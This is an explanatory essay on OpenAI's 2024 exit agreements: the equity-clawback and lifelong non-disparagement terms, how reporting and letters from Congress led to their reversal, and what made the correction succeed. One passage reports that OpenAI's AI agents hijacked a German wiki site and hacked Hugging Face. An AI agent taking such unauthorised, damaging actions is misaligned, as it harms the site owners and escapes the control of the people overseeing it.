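# OpenAI's May 2024 reversal of its equity clawback and non-disparagement terms, and why the correction succeeded

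## The exit terms, the reversal and the question they raise

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign an exit agreement or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement barred them for life from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the restriction existed. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), a report for the news site Vox, made the arrangement public. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Within a week of the Vox report, OpenAI had withdrawn the threat and begun releasing people from the restriction. The episode is a fairly clear example of an AI company undoing a mistake, and it raises the question of what made the correction possible.

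### What a departing employee stood to lose

An invented employee, Nora, joins OpenAI with a grant of 400 units of equity that the company values at $5,000 each, or $2 million in total. The equity *vests*, meaning that it becomes hers in instalments as she keeps working, and OpenAI's grants vested evenly over four years. (Startups usually hold back the first quarter until an employee has stayed a full year. OpenAI has since dropped this "cliff" (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*).) After three years Nora resigns, with 300 vested units and 100 unvested ones. The 100 lapse, which is normal. She regards the 300 as pay she has already received, and most people in her trade would agree. Piper considered it normal for a Silicon Valley company to ask for secrecy, but unusual to make vested equity depend on it.

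Nora's units are profit participation units (PPUs), not shares. OpenAI gave PPUs to its staff at that time, and each was a claim on future profits up to a cap. Raines explained in *OpenAI isn't selling equity* that a PPU pays nothing unless the company makes a profit, so an employee who wants money from it before then has to find a buyer. OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap, and in January 2026 the company replaced PPUs with ordinary stock units, according to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026).

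Holders find buyers through a *tender offer*, a sale that a private company organises with investors it chooses. OpenAI completed one in February 2024 that valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). The company decides who may take part and how much they may sell. In a sale to the Japanese investor SoftBank that December, eligible current staff could each sell up to $10 million, while former staff were assured of only $2 million if too many people wanted to sell, Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*. Even these rules were looser than those of earlier offers, which Goldman said had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors. So Nora has reason to fear that OpenAI might cancel her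 300 units, or that it might let her keep them but exclude her from the sales where she could turn them into money.

If the price has doubled by the time she leaves, her vested units would fetch $3 million. If she puts the chance of losing them at one in ten, refusing to sign has an expected cost of $300,000, whether or not OpenAI ever cancels anyone's equity. OpenAI's statement that it had never taken back a vested unit therefore doesn't show that the threat had no effect on departing employees.

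### What the signature gave away

The exit agreement was, first, a *general release*, a waiver of legal claims against the company. If OpenAI had discriminated against Nora, she would be giving up her right to sue over it. Employers commonly buy such waivers with severance pay. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), in *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*, explains that the employer has to offer "consideration", meaning "something of value to which a person is not already entitled". Holiday pay that the worker has already earned does not count. By that reasoning, Nora's 300 units seem not to count either, since she already has them, unless the papers she signed on joining made them conditional from the start. The guidance covers only discrimination claims and does not establish how a court would have ruled on OpenAI's terms,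 but it does show why the exact wording of the contracts matters so much.

Two further promises are easy to confuse. A *confidentiality clause* bars Nora from disclosing private information, such as the design of an unreleased model, even to praise it. A *non-disparagement clause* bars her from criticizing the company, even when she relies only on public facts. If OpenAI publishes a safety report and Nora writes that the tests in it look rushed, she has broken the second promise without revealing anything secret. OpenAI's confidentiality terms also covered the exit agreement itself, so Nora could not explain that a non-disparagement clause was keeping her silent, and a stranger could easily mistake her silence for contentment.

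A non-disparagement clause may be *mutual*, meaning OpenAI also promises not to disparage Nora. Whether a clause was mutual mattered in the reversal.

### The reversal

Piper's report appeared on 17 May 2024. On 23 May OpenAI sent former employees a release notice, described in a CNBC report carried by its sister outlet NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the person had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also promised to remove those clauses from its standard exit paperwork. People whose clause was mutual stayed bound, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) put the number released at "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI's public statement covered equity and disparagement but not confidentiality.

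### Why the silence of former staff matters

These terms matter beyond employment law because outsiders depend heavily on AI companies for information about what those companies do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in arguing for whistleblower protections, observes that most of what the public knows about AI developers' practices comes from what the developers choose to disclose. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter from thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argues that the companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell anyone else. Staff are therefore "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

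The letter's signatories asked companies to give up non-disparagement terms for risk-related criticism altogether. They asked for less on confidentiality, accepting that trade secrets deserve protection. The distinction seems right, because a company has an interest in keeping its model designs from competitors, and it is much harder to name a comparable interest in stopping a former engineer from discussing a published report.

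Events in 2026 have mostly strengthened the case for hearing from insiders. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, hijacked a German wiki site, and that the company reportedly knew for months before independent researchers revealed it. The researchers found this without a whistleblower, so insiders are not the only source of such information. Invited inspectors can also provide it, though their access has been limited so far. After OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face, two outside research groups got six days to inspect.

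That autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who said publicly that the stated reasons were pretexts and that the company was punishing them for being outspoken or for working with outside groups. OpenAI answered that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but they at least heard both accounts. A former employee who had signed the old exit agreement would have risked losing all their vested equity by posting the same accusations.

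The law gives such people little protection. Nolan quotes the policy lawyer Charlie Bullock, who explains that California protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to the press or to private groups. Bullock doubts that the law should protect disclosures to private groups. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, introduced in May 2025, was still pending in November 2026. Because statute protects so little speech, the contract largely determines what a former employee can safely say. Such contracts are still used elsewhere in the industry. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain were protesting against their own lifelong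 non-disparagement clause in the autumn of 2026.

### The five steps of a correction

Here, a *correction* means an attempt to undo a decision after it has taken effect and people have judged it a mistake. Dividing a correction into steps is useful because an attempt can fail at any step, and failures at different steps look quite different.

1. **Someone notices the fault.** Secrecy made this hard at OpenAI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from the weeks after the Vox report, argues that even many current employees had not realised that the company was silencing their former colleagues.
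2. **Someone traces it to a decision.** Quiet among former staff could come from loyalty, tact or a busy new job. To blame a policy, somebody needs a document or a witness.
3. **Someone has the authority to change it.** A one-way promise of silence benefits OpenAI alone, so OpenAI can waive it without asking a court, a regulator or the other party. A mutual clause is less simple, because the former employee holds a promise too. OpenAI's statement gave no reason for its exception, but this may be it.
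4. **They change it.** New paperwork for future leavers does nothing for people who signed the old version. They need a release of their own.
5. **Others verify the change.** Here the secrecy causes trouble again. A person still under the old terms may be unable to say so, which means that an outsider who hears nothing cannot tell a released employee with no complaints from a bound one. The same post pointed to how few people had publicly confirmed their release.

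The early steps resemble a model from the sociology of law. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (online edition 2024), Felstiner, Abel and Sarat describe how people come to perceive an injury they had not noticed ("naming"), turn it into a grievance against someone ("blaming"), and then into a dispute ("claiming"). They stress that each stage is unstable and often incomplete. Naming and blaming correspond to the first two steps above, and claiming takes the complaint to whoever has the authority to act on it. Their model explains how a dispute starts, but a correction also requires changing the terms and checking that the change is real.

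### Three claims about why it worked

The explanation tested here is that this correction succeeded because OpenAI gave up little by making it, because the fault had become visible, and because no AI capability had spread too far to be withdrawn. Each of these reasons is a separate claim with a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that corrections fail without the feature in question, so one clear success without it would refute the claim. The weak version is that the feature only makes success more likely, and refuting that would take a number of cases.

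**OpenAI may have had little to lose by changing the terms.** It said it had never used the power it gave up, and letting people speak required no payment. This explanation would be weaker if the change seriously hurt OpenAI, through lost legal protection or damaging disclosures, and OpenAI had foreseen this and gone ahead anyway. It would also be weaker if other companies had refused corrections that required just as little of them. The estimate of what OpenAI stood to lose has to rest on something other than its decision to make the change, because otherwise the explanation could never be wrong. The estimate also has to account for the harm to OpenAI of keeping the terms, which rose sharply once they were public, so the change may only have been less harmful than the alternative.

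On the **visibility** account, OpenAI acted because people outside the small circle that ran the exit process could finally see the terms. Sayidali and colleagues take this view, writing that the company backed down in the face of media coverage. Proof that OpenAI had decided to drop the terms before any outsider learned of them would be strong evidence against this account. Cases where everyone could see a fault and the company did not act would show only that visibility is not enough by itself. The account also needs to specify who must see the fault, since executives, current staff and newspaper readers may all learn of it at different times, and perhaps only one of those audiences matters.

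The correction may have succeeded because there had been no *diffusion*, the spread of a capability to holders who cannot be made to give it back. The standard example is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work: once a company publishes them, anyone with a copy can keep running the model whatever the company later decides. An exit agreement has two parties, and OpenAI had records of the people on the other side. The idea goes back to David Collingridge, a British historian of science. *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates his dilemma: early in a technology's life, people know too little about its harms to control it well, and by the time they know enough, it has become embedded in economic and social life. Without that kind of spread, OpenAI's exit terms may have escaped the dilemma. A successful correction after wide diffusion would count against the strong reading,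 that correction requires the absence of diffusion. Failures where nothing had spread would show that the absence of diffusion does not guarantee success.

The no-diffusion claim has to be stated narrowly, because the terms could do lasting harm without anything spreading. Withdrawing them could not recover what people would have said while they were in force. If Nora had left in 2022 with a warning about a product launch, a release in 2024 would let her speak two years too late for the warning to be useful.

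Even with the claims stated this precisely, we can't tell from this episode which is correct, because all three features were present and the correction succeeded. Any one of the features might have been responsible, or any two together, or all three, or none of them. The events of May 2024 are equally consistent with all eight possibilities. There is also a serious candidate for a cause other than these features. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now* that AI companies give way partly because many people inside them want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear losing the staff they need. In this case, the people whose equity was under threat included OpenAI's current employees, all of whom would eventually leave. To tell these explanations apart, we need the order of events inside OpenAI, and then other cases in which one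 of the features was missing.

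## What the contracts and letters said

On 22 May 2024, five days after its first report, Vox published a second, with some of the documents it was based on. The next day it added three versions of OpenAI's exit papers. From these we can tell that OpenAI had spread the threat over several documents that an employee would see years apart. Nora would have accepted the first when she took her units and seen the last only after resigning.

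### How a waiver of claims became a promise of silence

OpenAI's staff held their units through two holding companies, Aestas Management Company and Aestas, LLC. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which took effect on 10 April 2023, gives a departing employee 60 days to sign "a general release of claims". If she doesn't, her units, including the vested ones, fall to zero, and she must return any profits the company has paid on them since she left.

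The agreement describes this release as a waiver covering everything up to the day Nora left. That description doesn't mention what she may say afterwards. But the same section requires the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and sets only three limits on what OpenAI may demand. Nora keeps her right to have the company cover certain legal liabilities, her claim to some payouts it wrongly failed to make, and her rights over anything it does after she leaves. None of these protects her freedom to criticise OpenAI. An employee who read the section carefully on joining could fairly have expected to sign only a waiver, while OpenAI could later argue that it had always been free to ask for more.

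After Nora resigned, she would have received a letter. In the 2024 version, OpenAI (2024) told departing employees in one sentence that they had to sign "a release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep their vested units. That description still sounded like an ordinary waiver. The agreement itself had 25 numbered paragraphs.

The agreement's first paragraph let Nora keep her vested units, and the second confirmed that she got nothing else of monetary value. OpenAI offered no severance pay and didn't waive its own claims against her. In exchange for keeping her units, she gave up her legal claims, including any for whistleblowing, and promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever". She could discuss them with her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, partner, parents and children, but she was liable if any of them disclosed the terms. She could not discuss them with former colleagues,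 even those who had signed the same agreement.

The non-disparagement clause covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party, with no exception for true statements. It also protected OpenAI's officers, directors, employees and investors, so Nora could not safely criticise Altman personally either. The clause applied only to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", which gave her some room. A former engineer could argue that a measured critique was meant to inform people, but she would have risked losing her equity if an arbitrator disagreed.

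The agreement barred Nora from criticizing OpenAI publicly, but it made an exception for government agencies. She could still file a complaint with one or give it information, though she waived any money from OpenAI that might result. She could also take part in collective action that labour law protects.

OpenAI seems to have asked departing employees not to disparage it before it began threatening their equity. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision had been in place since 2019. A former employee from 2017, commenting under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, recalled a non-disparagement promise with no equity attached, since OpenAI was then a non-profit and the commenter had no equity. The company later began paying people in units, which were valuable and could be withheld.

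### What counted as interference

The same paragraph of the release contains a non-interference clause, which people have read in two different ways. Nora promises not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with employees, founders, portfolio companies, suppliers, vendors or investors. The *Canaries* post interpreted this as a ban on anything that might damage the company's finances or reputation. Its main concern was former staff who had moved into government or safety testing. Many regulations would presumably make OpenAI less valuable, so on this reading an official who had signed could break the contract by doing their job.

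Jacob Hilton, who signed the open letter on the right to warn and had been under one of these agreements himself, thought this interpretation was much too broad. He thought the clause was meant to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships, so luring away a team of its engineers would breach it but supporting a costly regulation would not. The post recorded his objection on 1 June 2024 and said he might be right, but still took "interference" in contracts to mean anything that disrupts or impairs a business.

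Hilton's reading fits the text better. The clause protects relationships with particular groups, and neither regulators nor customers are among them. If it already banned every kind of harm to the business, the next sentence, on disparagement, would add almost nothing. Elsewhere OpenAI refers to "non-solicitation" obligations in the agreement, and this clause is the only one that could plausibly be meant. (That last point deserves less weight, because the same sentence mentions non-competition obligations that appear nowhere in the document. Whoever drafted it may have pasted the list from another form.)

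Still, a departing employee could hardly rely on the narrow reading. Courts often resolve doubts about a contract against the side that wrote it, but a clause in this one rules out reading it strictly against either party. Disputes went to private arbitration, and the loser would generally pay the winner's legal fees. Nora might think Hilton was 90 percent likely to be right and still decide not to write the article.

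### Three levers on vested equity

The first of OpenAI's three sources of leverage was the power to cancel units for not signing. The wording is surprisingly rigid, since units "shall be cancelled" if no acceptable release arrives within 60 days. OpenAI says it never cancelled the units of people who refused. If that is true, it must have declined to apply its own contract in those cases.

The second lever was a power to reduce vested units to zero after a termination. Vox described it as applying to anyone the company terminates, at its "sole and absolute discretion". The agreement for Aestas, LLC is narrower. OpenAI has full discretion over the units only after it removes the person as a member on one of a few listed grounds, and no longer working at OpenAI is not enough by itself. Some of the grounds are technical, such as having too many people with a financial interest behind one holding.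 The broad one applies if the company decides "in good faith" that the person's continued membership would be materially adverse to its interests, or that there is "Cause", the usual term for serious misconduct.

It is unclear how much this threatened critics. An employee whom OpenAI pushed out after a public quarrel might well have lost all their equity, if the company sincerely believed that a hostile part-owner would hurt it. It is less clear that OpenAI could have used the power against someone like Nora, who had resigned, because the section concerns the removal of members and the resignation letter had already ended her membership.

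OpenAI needed no such grounds to use the third lever, exclusion from tender offers. The agreement gives full control of these sales, including the price, to the manager of Aestas, an OpenAI company with Altman as its chief executive. Nora could not simply sell to a buyer she found herself, because any transfer required the company's consent. A former employee now at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote under the *Canaries* post that OpenAI had not allowed holders to give their units to charity or to a colleague.

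Leaving someone out of a sale was probably the most useful of the three powers for a company that wanted to punish them quietly. OpenAI could do this to Nora and still say, accurately, that she owned all 300 units, whereas cancelling them would be a definite act that she could take to a lawyer or a journalist.

Nora could still lose her equity after signing. If OpenAI proved that she had broken the release by criticising the company or revealing the terms, it could recover the units, along with legal fees and uncapped damages. Even if she kept every promise, the holding company could buy her out at fair market value at any time, ending her share in any later growth.

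### Seven days or sixty

The documents set two different deadlines. The holding-company agreement and the resignation letter both gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release, but the release itself became void if she didn't sign it within seven days. If she received it on 1 March, it would expire on 8 March, but she wouldn't lose her units until 30 April. Between those dates she could still keep her units by signing a release, but she would have to ask OpenAI for another copy, because only a release the company found acceptable would count.

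Seven days is a short time to find an employment lawyer, explain what a profit participation unit is and get advice on a decision worth millions of dollars. Yet by signing the release, Nora would have confirmed that she had used a lawyer or chosen not to, and that she was under no duress.

Vox found the seven-day limit in two cases and also obtained emails from people who had asked for longer. When one asked for another week, a company representative answered that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, the company replied that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that "we're just doing things by the book". The terms allowed 60 days, so even with two extra weeks, that employee could have signed well before any units were at risk. The warning accurately described what would eventually happen to someone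 who never signed, but it was a misleading answer to a request for two more weeks.

OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for the short deadline, such as wanting to finish its paperwork, but it is harder to find one for refusing more time to people who said they wanted legal advice.

Most people gave in, according to Vox. One former employee declined the first agreement and went to a lawyer. In later documents, OpenAI no longer threatened to cancel his units. Instead, it told him that unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other chance to sell that the company arranged.

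When a lawyer questioned the original threat, OpenAI looked for another way to get the same signature instead of defending it. This suggests that someone at the company doubted the threat would hold up, though perhaps a lawyer on OpenAI's side merely thought the tender-offer clause was safer to cite. Either way, the company had by then seen an objection to the threat itself and had responded by adjusting the threat.

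Altman's statement on 18 May that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity could be true even of a person whom the company had told he could never sell. When Vox asked whether OpenAI had excluded people from sales in this way or planned to, a spokesperson answered that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That answer covers people who join competitors but not people who refuse to sign. Vox could not establish who had authorised the threat.

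### Who knew

When the lawyer challenged OpenAI, the company cited the holding-company agreement as the source of its authority. The reporter Kelsey Piper checked the signature page and found that all three signatures were Altman's. He had signed once for the manager of Aestas and twice for its members, under a power to act on their behalf, so he had in effect signed for both sides.

In his 18 May apology, Altman said of the equity provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon told staff that "The team did catch this ~month ago" and accepted blame for the delay. The signatures make both statements harder to believe, though not equally.

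Altman signed a long agreement of the kind that lawyers prepare and chief executives often approve without reading closely. The 60-day rule is on page 51. That section doesn't mention disparagement, so even a careful reading would not have revealed what the release would later include. But it would have revealed that vested units could be cancelled, which is the provision Altman claimed not to know about. The documents show that he approved this power and had every opportunity to learn of it, but Gizmodo went too far in writing that they "suggest Altman did know". Failing to learn of it is a serious failing in a chief executive, but a different one from lying. Vox was more careful, writing that the papers "complicate" the executives' claims. It asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, and the company gave no direct answer.

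Kwon's position is more awkward. He signed the resignation letter as general counsel, alongside Diane Yoon, then the vice president in charge of staff. The letter is short and states the condition in plain language. Kwon could have signed it as a routine form, but a sentence in a short letter is much harder to miss than a section on page 51. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release, which offered the employee only equity they already had.

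Kwon's "this" is also vague. It could mean the equity condition itself, or the way OpenAI had joined that condition to a lifelong promise of silence. It is very hard to believe that the condition itself was a discovery of spring 2024, because the company's own representatives were citing it to departing employees that spring. Some people at OpenAI plainly knew about it, though it is unclear how far up the knowledge went. It is easier to believe that senior managers had missed the connection. The waiver and the promise of silence came from different documents, and a senior manager could have known about each without thinking about what they did together.

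If Kwon's timing is right, people inside OpenAI had noticed the fault around the middle of April, weeks before Vox published anything, which matters for the visibility explanation. But the published papers don't record a decision to remove it. The day and month are blacked out on the surviving copy of the letter, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI kept sending the same wording after the team caught the fault.

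Later reporting has raised more general doubts about Altman's candour. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarises an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who described memos by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, alleging a series of deceptions. This is a reason to put less weight on Altman's unsupported word, but it is weak evidence about the exit terms. A person with a record of misleading colleagues may still not have read page 51, and both of the named memo-writers later founded rival companies. A draft with Altman's comments on it, or an email from a lawyer explaining the clause, would be much stronger evidence.

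### Whether the threat kept people quiet

The emails show that OpenAI used the powers in its contracts as a threat to get signatures. The *Canaries* post estimated that more than 500 people may have signed, but nobody knows how many of them held back criticism as a result.

Hilton thought that enforcing one of these agreements would have made OpenAI look so bad that the agreements mattered mainly through how constrained each person felt, and added that outsiders can't easily tell how constrained that was. Some signers may have felt it strongly, while others may never have noticed the clause.

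The former employee at METR could not recall fear of financial penalties ever affecting their decisions, and had assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. They said signing probably still had some effect, because they wanted AI companies to trust them to keep agreements and protect confidential information. They thought other pressures did more to keep people quiet, especially ordinary confidentiality duties and the informal ways a company can make life difficult for a critic's colleagues.

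There is good reason to doubt that this experience was typical. The person had already sold all their OpenAI equity and was writing after the company had told them it would release them from the clause. A former employee who still held $3 million in units and had received no such message had much more to fear and was much less likely to post a comment about their experience. If the experience was typical, the equity threat led many people to sign but did little more to keep them quiet.

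## Which pressure came before which concession, May to August 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and resigned in April 2024. He told the company he could not sign its exit agreement because he thought the policy was unethical, and OpenAI accepted this. Most departing employees signed, and so promised to keep the terms secret. Because Kokotajlo had not signed, he was one of the few people who could tell outsiders what leaving had cost.

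He did so in an online discussion that the forum user simeon_c had started to try to raise money to compensate him. Kokotajlo found the equity hard to value but wrote that it "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". When asked about the figure, he explained that for every $85 he gave up, his family had $15 left. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) puts the equity at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family had about $350,000 left. He wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later but had no particular revelation or criticism in mind yet, and he wasn't sure the sacrifice had been worth it.

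The same discussion shows how hard the fault was to see from outside. One commenter assumed that Kokotajlo meant unvested equity, which people usually lose when they quit, and only later added a correction. Kokotajlo had confirmed his loss publicly before Vox published anything, and OpenAI hadn't announced any change in response. So having the information available somewhere isn't enough to make a fault visible in the sense that matters here. Readers of the forum could learn that one man had given up a fortune, but not that every departing employee faced the same choice.

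Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he had kept his equity, but we can't tell whether OpenAI would have let him keep it under the original terms. The holding-company agreement gave departing employees 60 days to sign, so the deadline for someone who left in April was 31 May at the earliest. OpenAI promised on 23 May not to cancel anyone's vested units, so it never had to decide whether to cancel his or make an exception for him.

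### Six days in May

Most of OpenAI's concessions came in the week after the first Vox report, but not all at once.

| Date in 2024 | Pressure just before | What OpenAI conceded | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–18 May | First Vox report | No cancellation for people who refuse to sign | People who had signed |
| 18 May | A day of coverage and anger among staff | Altman apologises and offers to "fix" old agreements on request | Anyone who doesn't ask |
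| 22–23 May | Vox obtains and publishes the documents | Release notice to former staff | Mutual clauses, access to share sales |
| Week of 17 June | Questions from former staff, then a CNBC report | Equal sale limits, no forced buy-outs | Equal priority when a sale has too many sellers |
| 31 July | Letter from five senators | The May promise again | A commitment on access to share sales |
| 1 August | Letter from Senator Grassley | A statement that OpenAI had "voided" the terms in May | Copies of the new agreements |

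OpenAI didn't comment in time for Piper's report on 17 May. After it appeared, a spokesperson said the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people left without signing. People with knowledge of the company told Piper they saw this as a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

That reply is true only in the narrow sense that, if OpenAI really had never cancelled a unit, its practice had not changed. But its representatives had been telling departing employees that their equity was at risk, and now the company was saying that it wasn't, which is a large change for an employee deciding whether to sign. The new promise also covered only people like Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign. If Nora had already signed, the promise did not help her, because she was still bound not to criticise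 OpenAI and could still lose her 300 units for doing so.

Altman went further on 18 May. He apologised, wrote that the team had been fixing the standard exit paperwork for "the past month or so", and said that any former employee who had signed and was worried could contact him. This was the first offer to people who had already signed. To take it up, though, Nora would have had to write to the chief executive and more or less tell him that she wanted to be free to criticise him, in return for an unspecified "fix". As one commenter in the forum discussion pointed out to Kokotajlo, the offer didn't cover him because he hadn't signed.

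OpenAI offered to release everyone on 22 May, the day Vox published the documents. Vox's story included an emailed statement in which OpenAI said it was contacting former employees to release them. An evening update added a "fuller statement", so the shorter one had probably been in the story from the start. If so, OpenAI made the promise before the public had seen the contracts. It already knew that a reporter had them, because Vox had been asking how the clauses came to be there, so it may have been responding to coverage it expected. That still fits the visibility explanation, but it means that a journalist's question, backed by documents, may be enough to start a correction.

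OpenAI sent out the release notice on 23 May. According to CNBC, the company addressed it to each former employee and also shared it with current staff. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that the former employee might have been told to sign a general release with a non-disparagement clause to keep their vested units. It promised not to cancel those units "Regardless of whether you executed the Agreement", which covered both Nora and Kokotajlo. OpenAI also said it would not enforce any non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms the person had signed. The main improvement on Altman's offer was that former employees did not have to ask for any of this.

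The exception for mutual clauses appeared in OpenAI's public statement, where the company said it would release former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". CNBC, however, describes the notice as a promise not to enforce the clause, which is weaker than a release. A release ends the obligation, but a promise not to enforce it leaves the clause in the contract, so a former employee has to trust that the company or a court will treat the assurance as binding.

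Neither text dealt with tender offers, although Vox had just reported that OpenAI had threatened to exclude a former employee from them. Vox called the release "a huge step forward" but argued that OpenAI should also promise never to exclude anyone from a sale for refusing to sign or for criticising the company. After 23 May, Nora could probably speak without losing her 300 units, but she still had no assurance that she could sell them.

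### The right to sell

Former employees noticed the gap at once. In late May, one wrote to ask OpenAI whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers "under any circumstances", and whether it would ever force former employees to sell their units back. He had received no answer when CNBC published *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* on 11 June 2024. OpenAI told CNBC that it was responding to individual inquiries.

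CNBC had obtained an internal document in which OpenAI explained how its three share sales since 2021 had worked. Former employees typically sold months after current staff, and in at least two of the sales they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current staff could sell $10 million. People who had joined competitors sold outside the official tender offer, directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved. OpenAI justified this by saying that the law required it to give all sellers in a tender offer the same information, which had included unannounced details of its dealings with Microsoft. That seems a reasonable concern about competitors, but it doesn't explain why a former employee who had gone to teach at a university could sell only one-fifth as much as current staff.

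The forced buy-out clause, which let OpenAI redeem units at fair market value, worried people more. Former employees said that each time they received a grant, they had to tell the US tax authority that its fair market value was $0. Some asked OpenAI whether this meant it could take their units for nothing. OpenAI answered that it had never required a repurchase at $0, but that did not rule out its doing so later.

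OpenAI made a partial concession in its comments to CNBC on 10 June. In May a spokesperson had told Vox that former employees had been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked. In June the company added that this held regardless of "what they signed at departure", which the earlier answer had not covered. OpenAI was still describing what it had done for "eligible" people and expected to keep doing.

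OpenAI changed the rules the following week, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* reported on 24 June. Current and former employees would have the same sales limit, and those who had left for competitors would join the same tender offers as other former employees. OpenAI would not enforce the forced buy-out clause, and promised to revise its documents to match. It kept one advantage for current staff, who would have priority if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. CNBC also noted that OpenAI had not said whether former employees could join "donation rounds", in which current staff could give vested equity to charity and gain a tax benefit.

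If Nora's units had doubled in price, she would have $3 million to sell. Under the old limit she could have sold $2 million and would have had to wait for another sale, perhaps a year later, to sell the rest. Under the new limit she could sell everything at once, provided there were enough buyers. There might not have been enough in the SoftBank sale that December. Goldman reported that eligible holders had $2 billion of stock to sell and that SoftBank would buy at most $1.6 billion. If everyone had tried to sell as much as they could, former employees would have been left holding the $400 million that SoftBank didn't buy. OpenAI guaranteed that each of them could sell at least $2 million, the old limit.

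Former employees working for competitors gained the most. Goldman pointed out that even Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to found its rival Anthropic, seemed to meet the conditions for the December sale.

In making the June change, OpenAI seems to have been more concerned about the people who held its units, most of whom it still needed to work there, than about its public image. It put the new rules in a document on the software its staff used to manage their equity. CNBC found out independently and got no immediate comment from the company. If its image had been the main concern, OpenAI would presumably have announced the change publicly. But companies usually keep the rules of private share sales confidential, which could also explain the quiet announcement.

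How much CNBC's reporting contributed is also unclear. The change followed its article by about a week, but the former employee had asked specifically about forced sales some three weeks earlier. OpenAI had also announced a new finance chief, Sarah Friar, the day before the article, and she might well have wanted to tidy up the rules on share sales. Publicity may have sped up this change, but it has more possible causes than the change in May.

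### Letters from Congress

By July former employees had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission. On 22 July five senators, four Democrats and an independent, sent Altman a letter with twelve questions (U.S. Senate, 2024). Most concerned other matters, including cybersecurity and an earlier pledge of computing power for safety research, but two were about the exit terms. The senators cited Vox's report of 22 May and asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked it to commit to removing any other provision it could use to penalise people who raised concerns publicly, such as the power to keep employees out of tender offers.

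Kwon replied on 31 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that he gave the same answer on non-disparagement as in May, with the same exception for mutual clauses. He answered the other question by repeating that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so, whatever a person had signed. That didn't address the senators' example of excluding someone from a sale, which doesn't cancel their equity.

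The omission is odd, because OpenAI had a fairly good answer. It had equalised the sale limits and given up forced buy-outs only six weeks before. Perhaps it didn't want to describe an internal policy to Congress, or to make a commitment that senators could later hold it to. Whatever the reason, a former employee who read the reply would not have learned whether criticising OpenAI could still shut her out of a sale.

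The next day Senator Chuck Grassley (2024), a Republican, asked OpenAI for copies of its updated agreements. His staff had already requested records on 19 and 29 July, but The Washington Post (2024) reported that OpenAI had not yet supplied them. The Post also quoted an OpenAI spokesperson, who responded to the letter in stronger language than the company had used before, saying it had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees back in May". Altman also used the word "voided", for both those provisions and the power to cancel vested equity.

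The spokesperson's statement differed slightly from what OpenAI had said in May, when it promised former employees that it would not enforce the terms but excluded people with mutual clauses. Kwon had repeated that exception to the senators only a day before the spokesperson said "all". The spokesperson was most likely simplifying, but anyone who still had a mutual clause and trusted the newspaper version could have got into trouble.

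In August Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, sent another letter about the exit terms and OpenAI's handling of safety concerns. According to the law firm Orrick (2024), they asked for information about the company's internal line for raising concerns and its employee handbook, among other things, by 22 August. Like Grassley, they were largely checking whether the changes were real.

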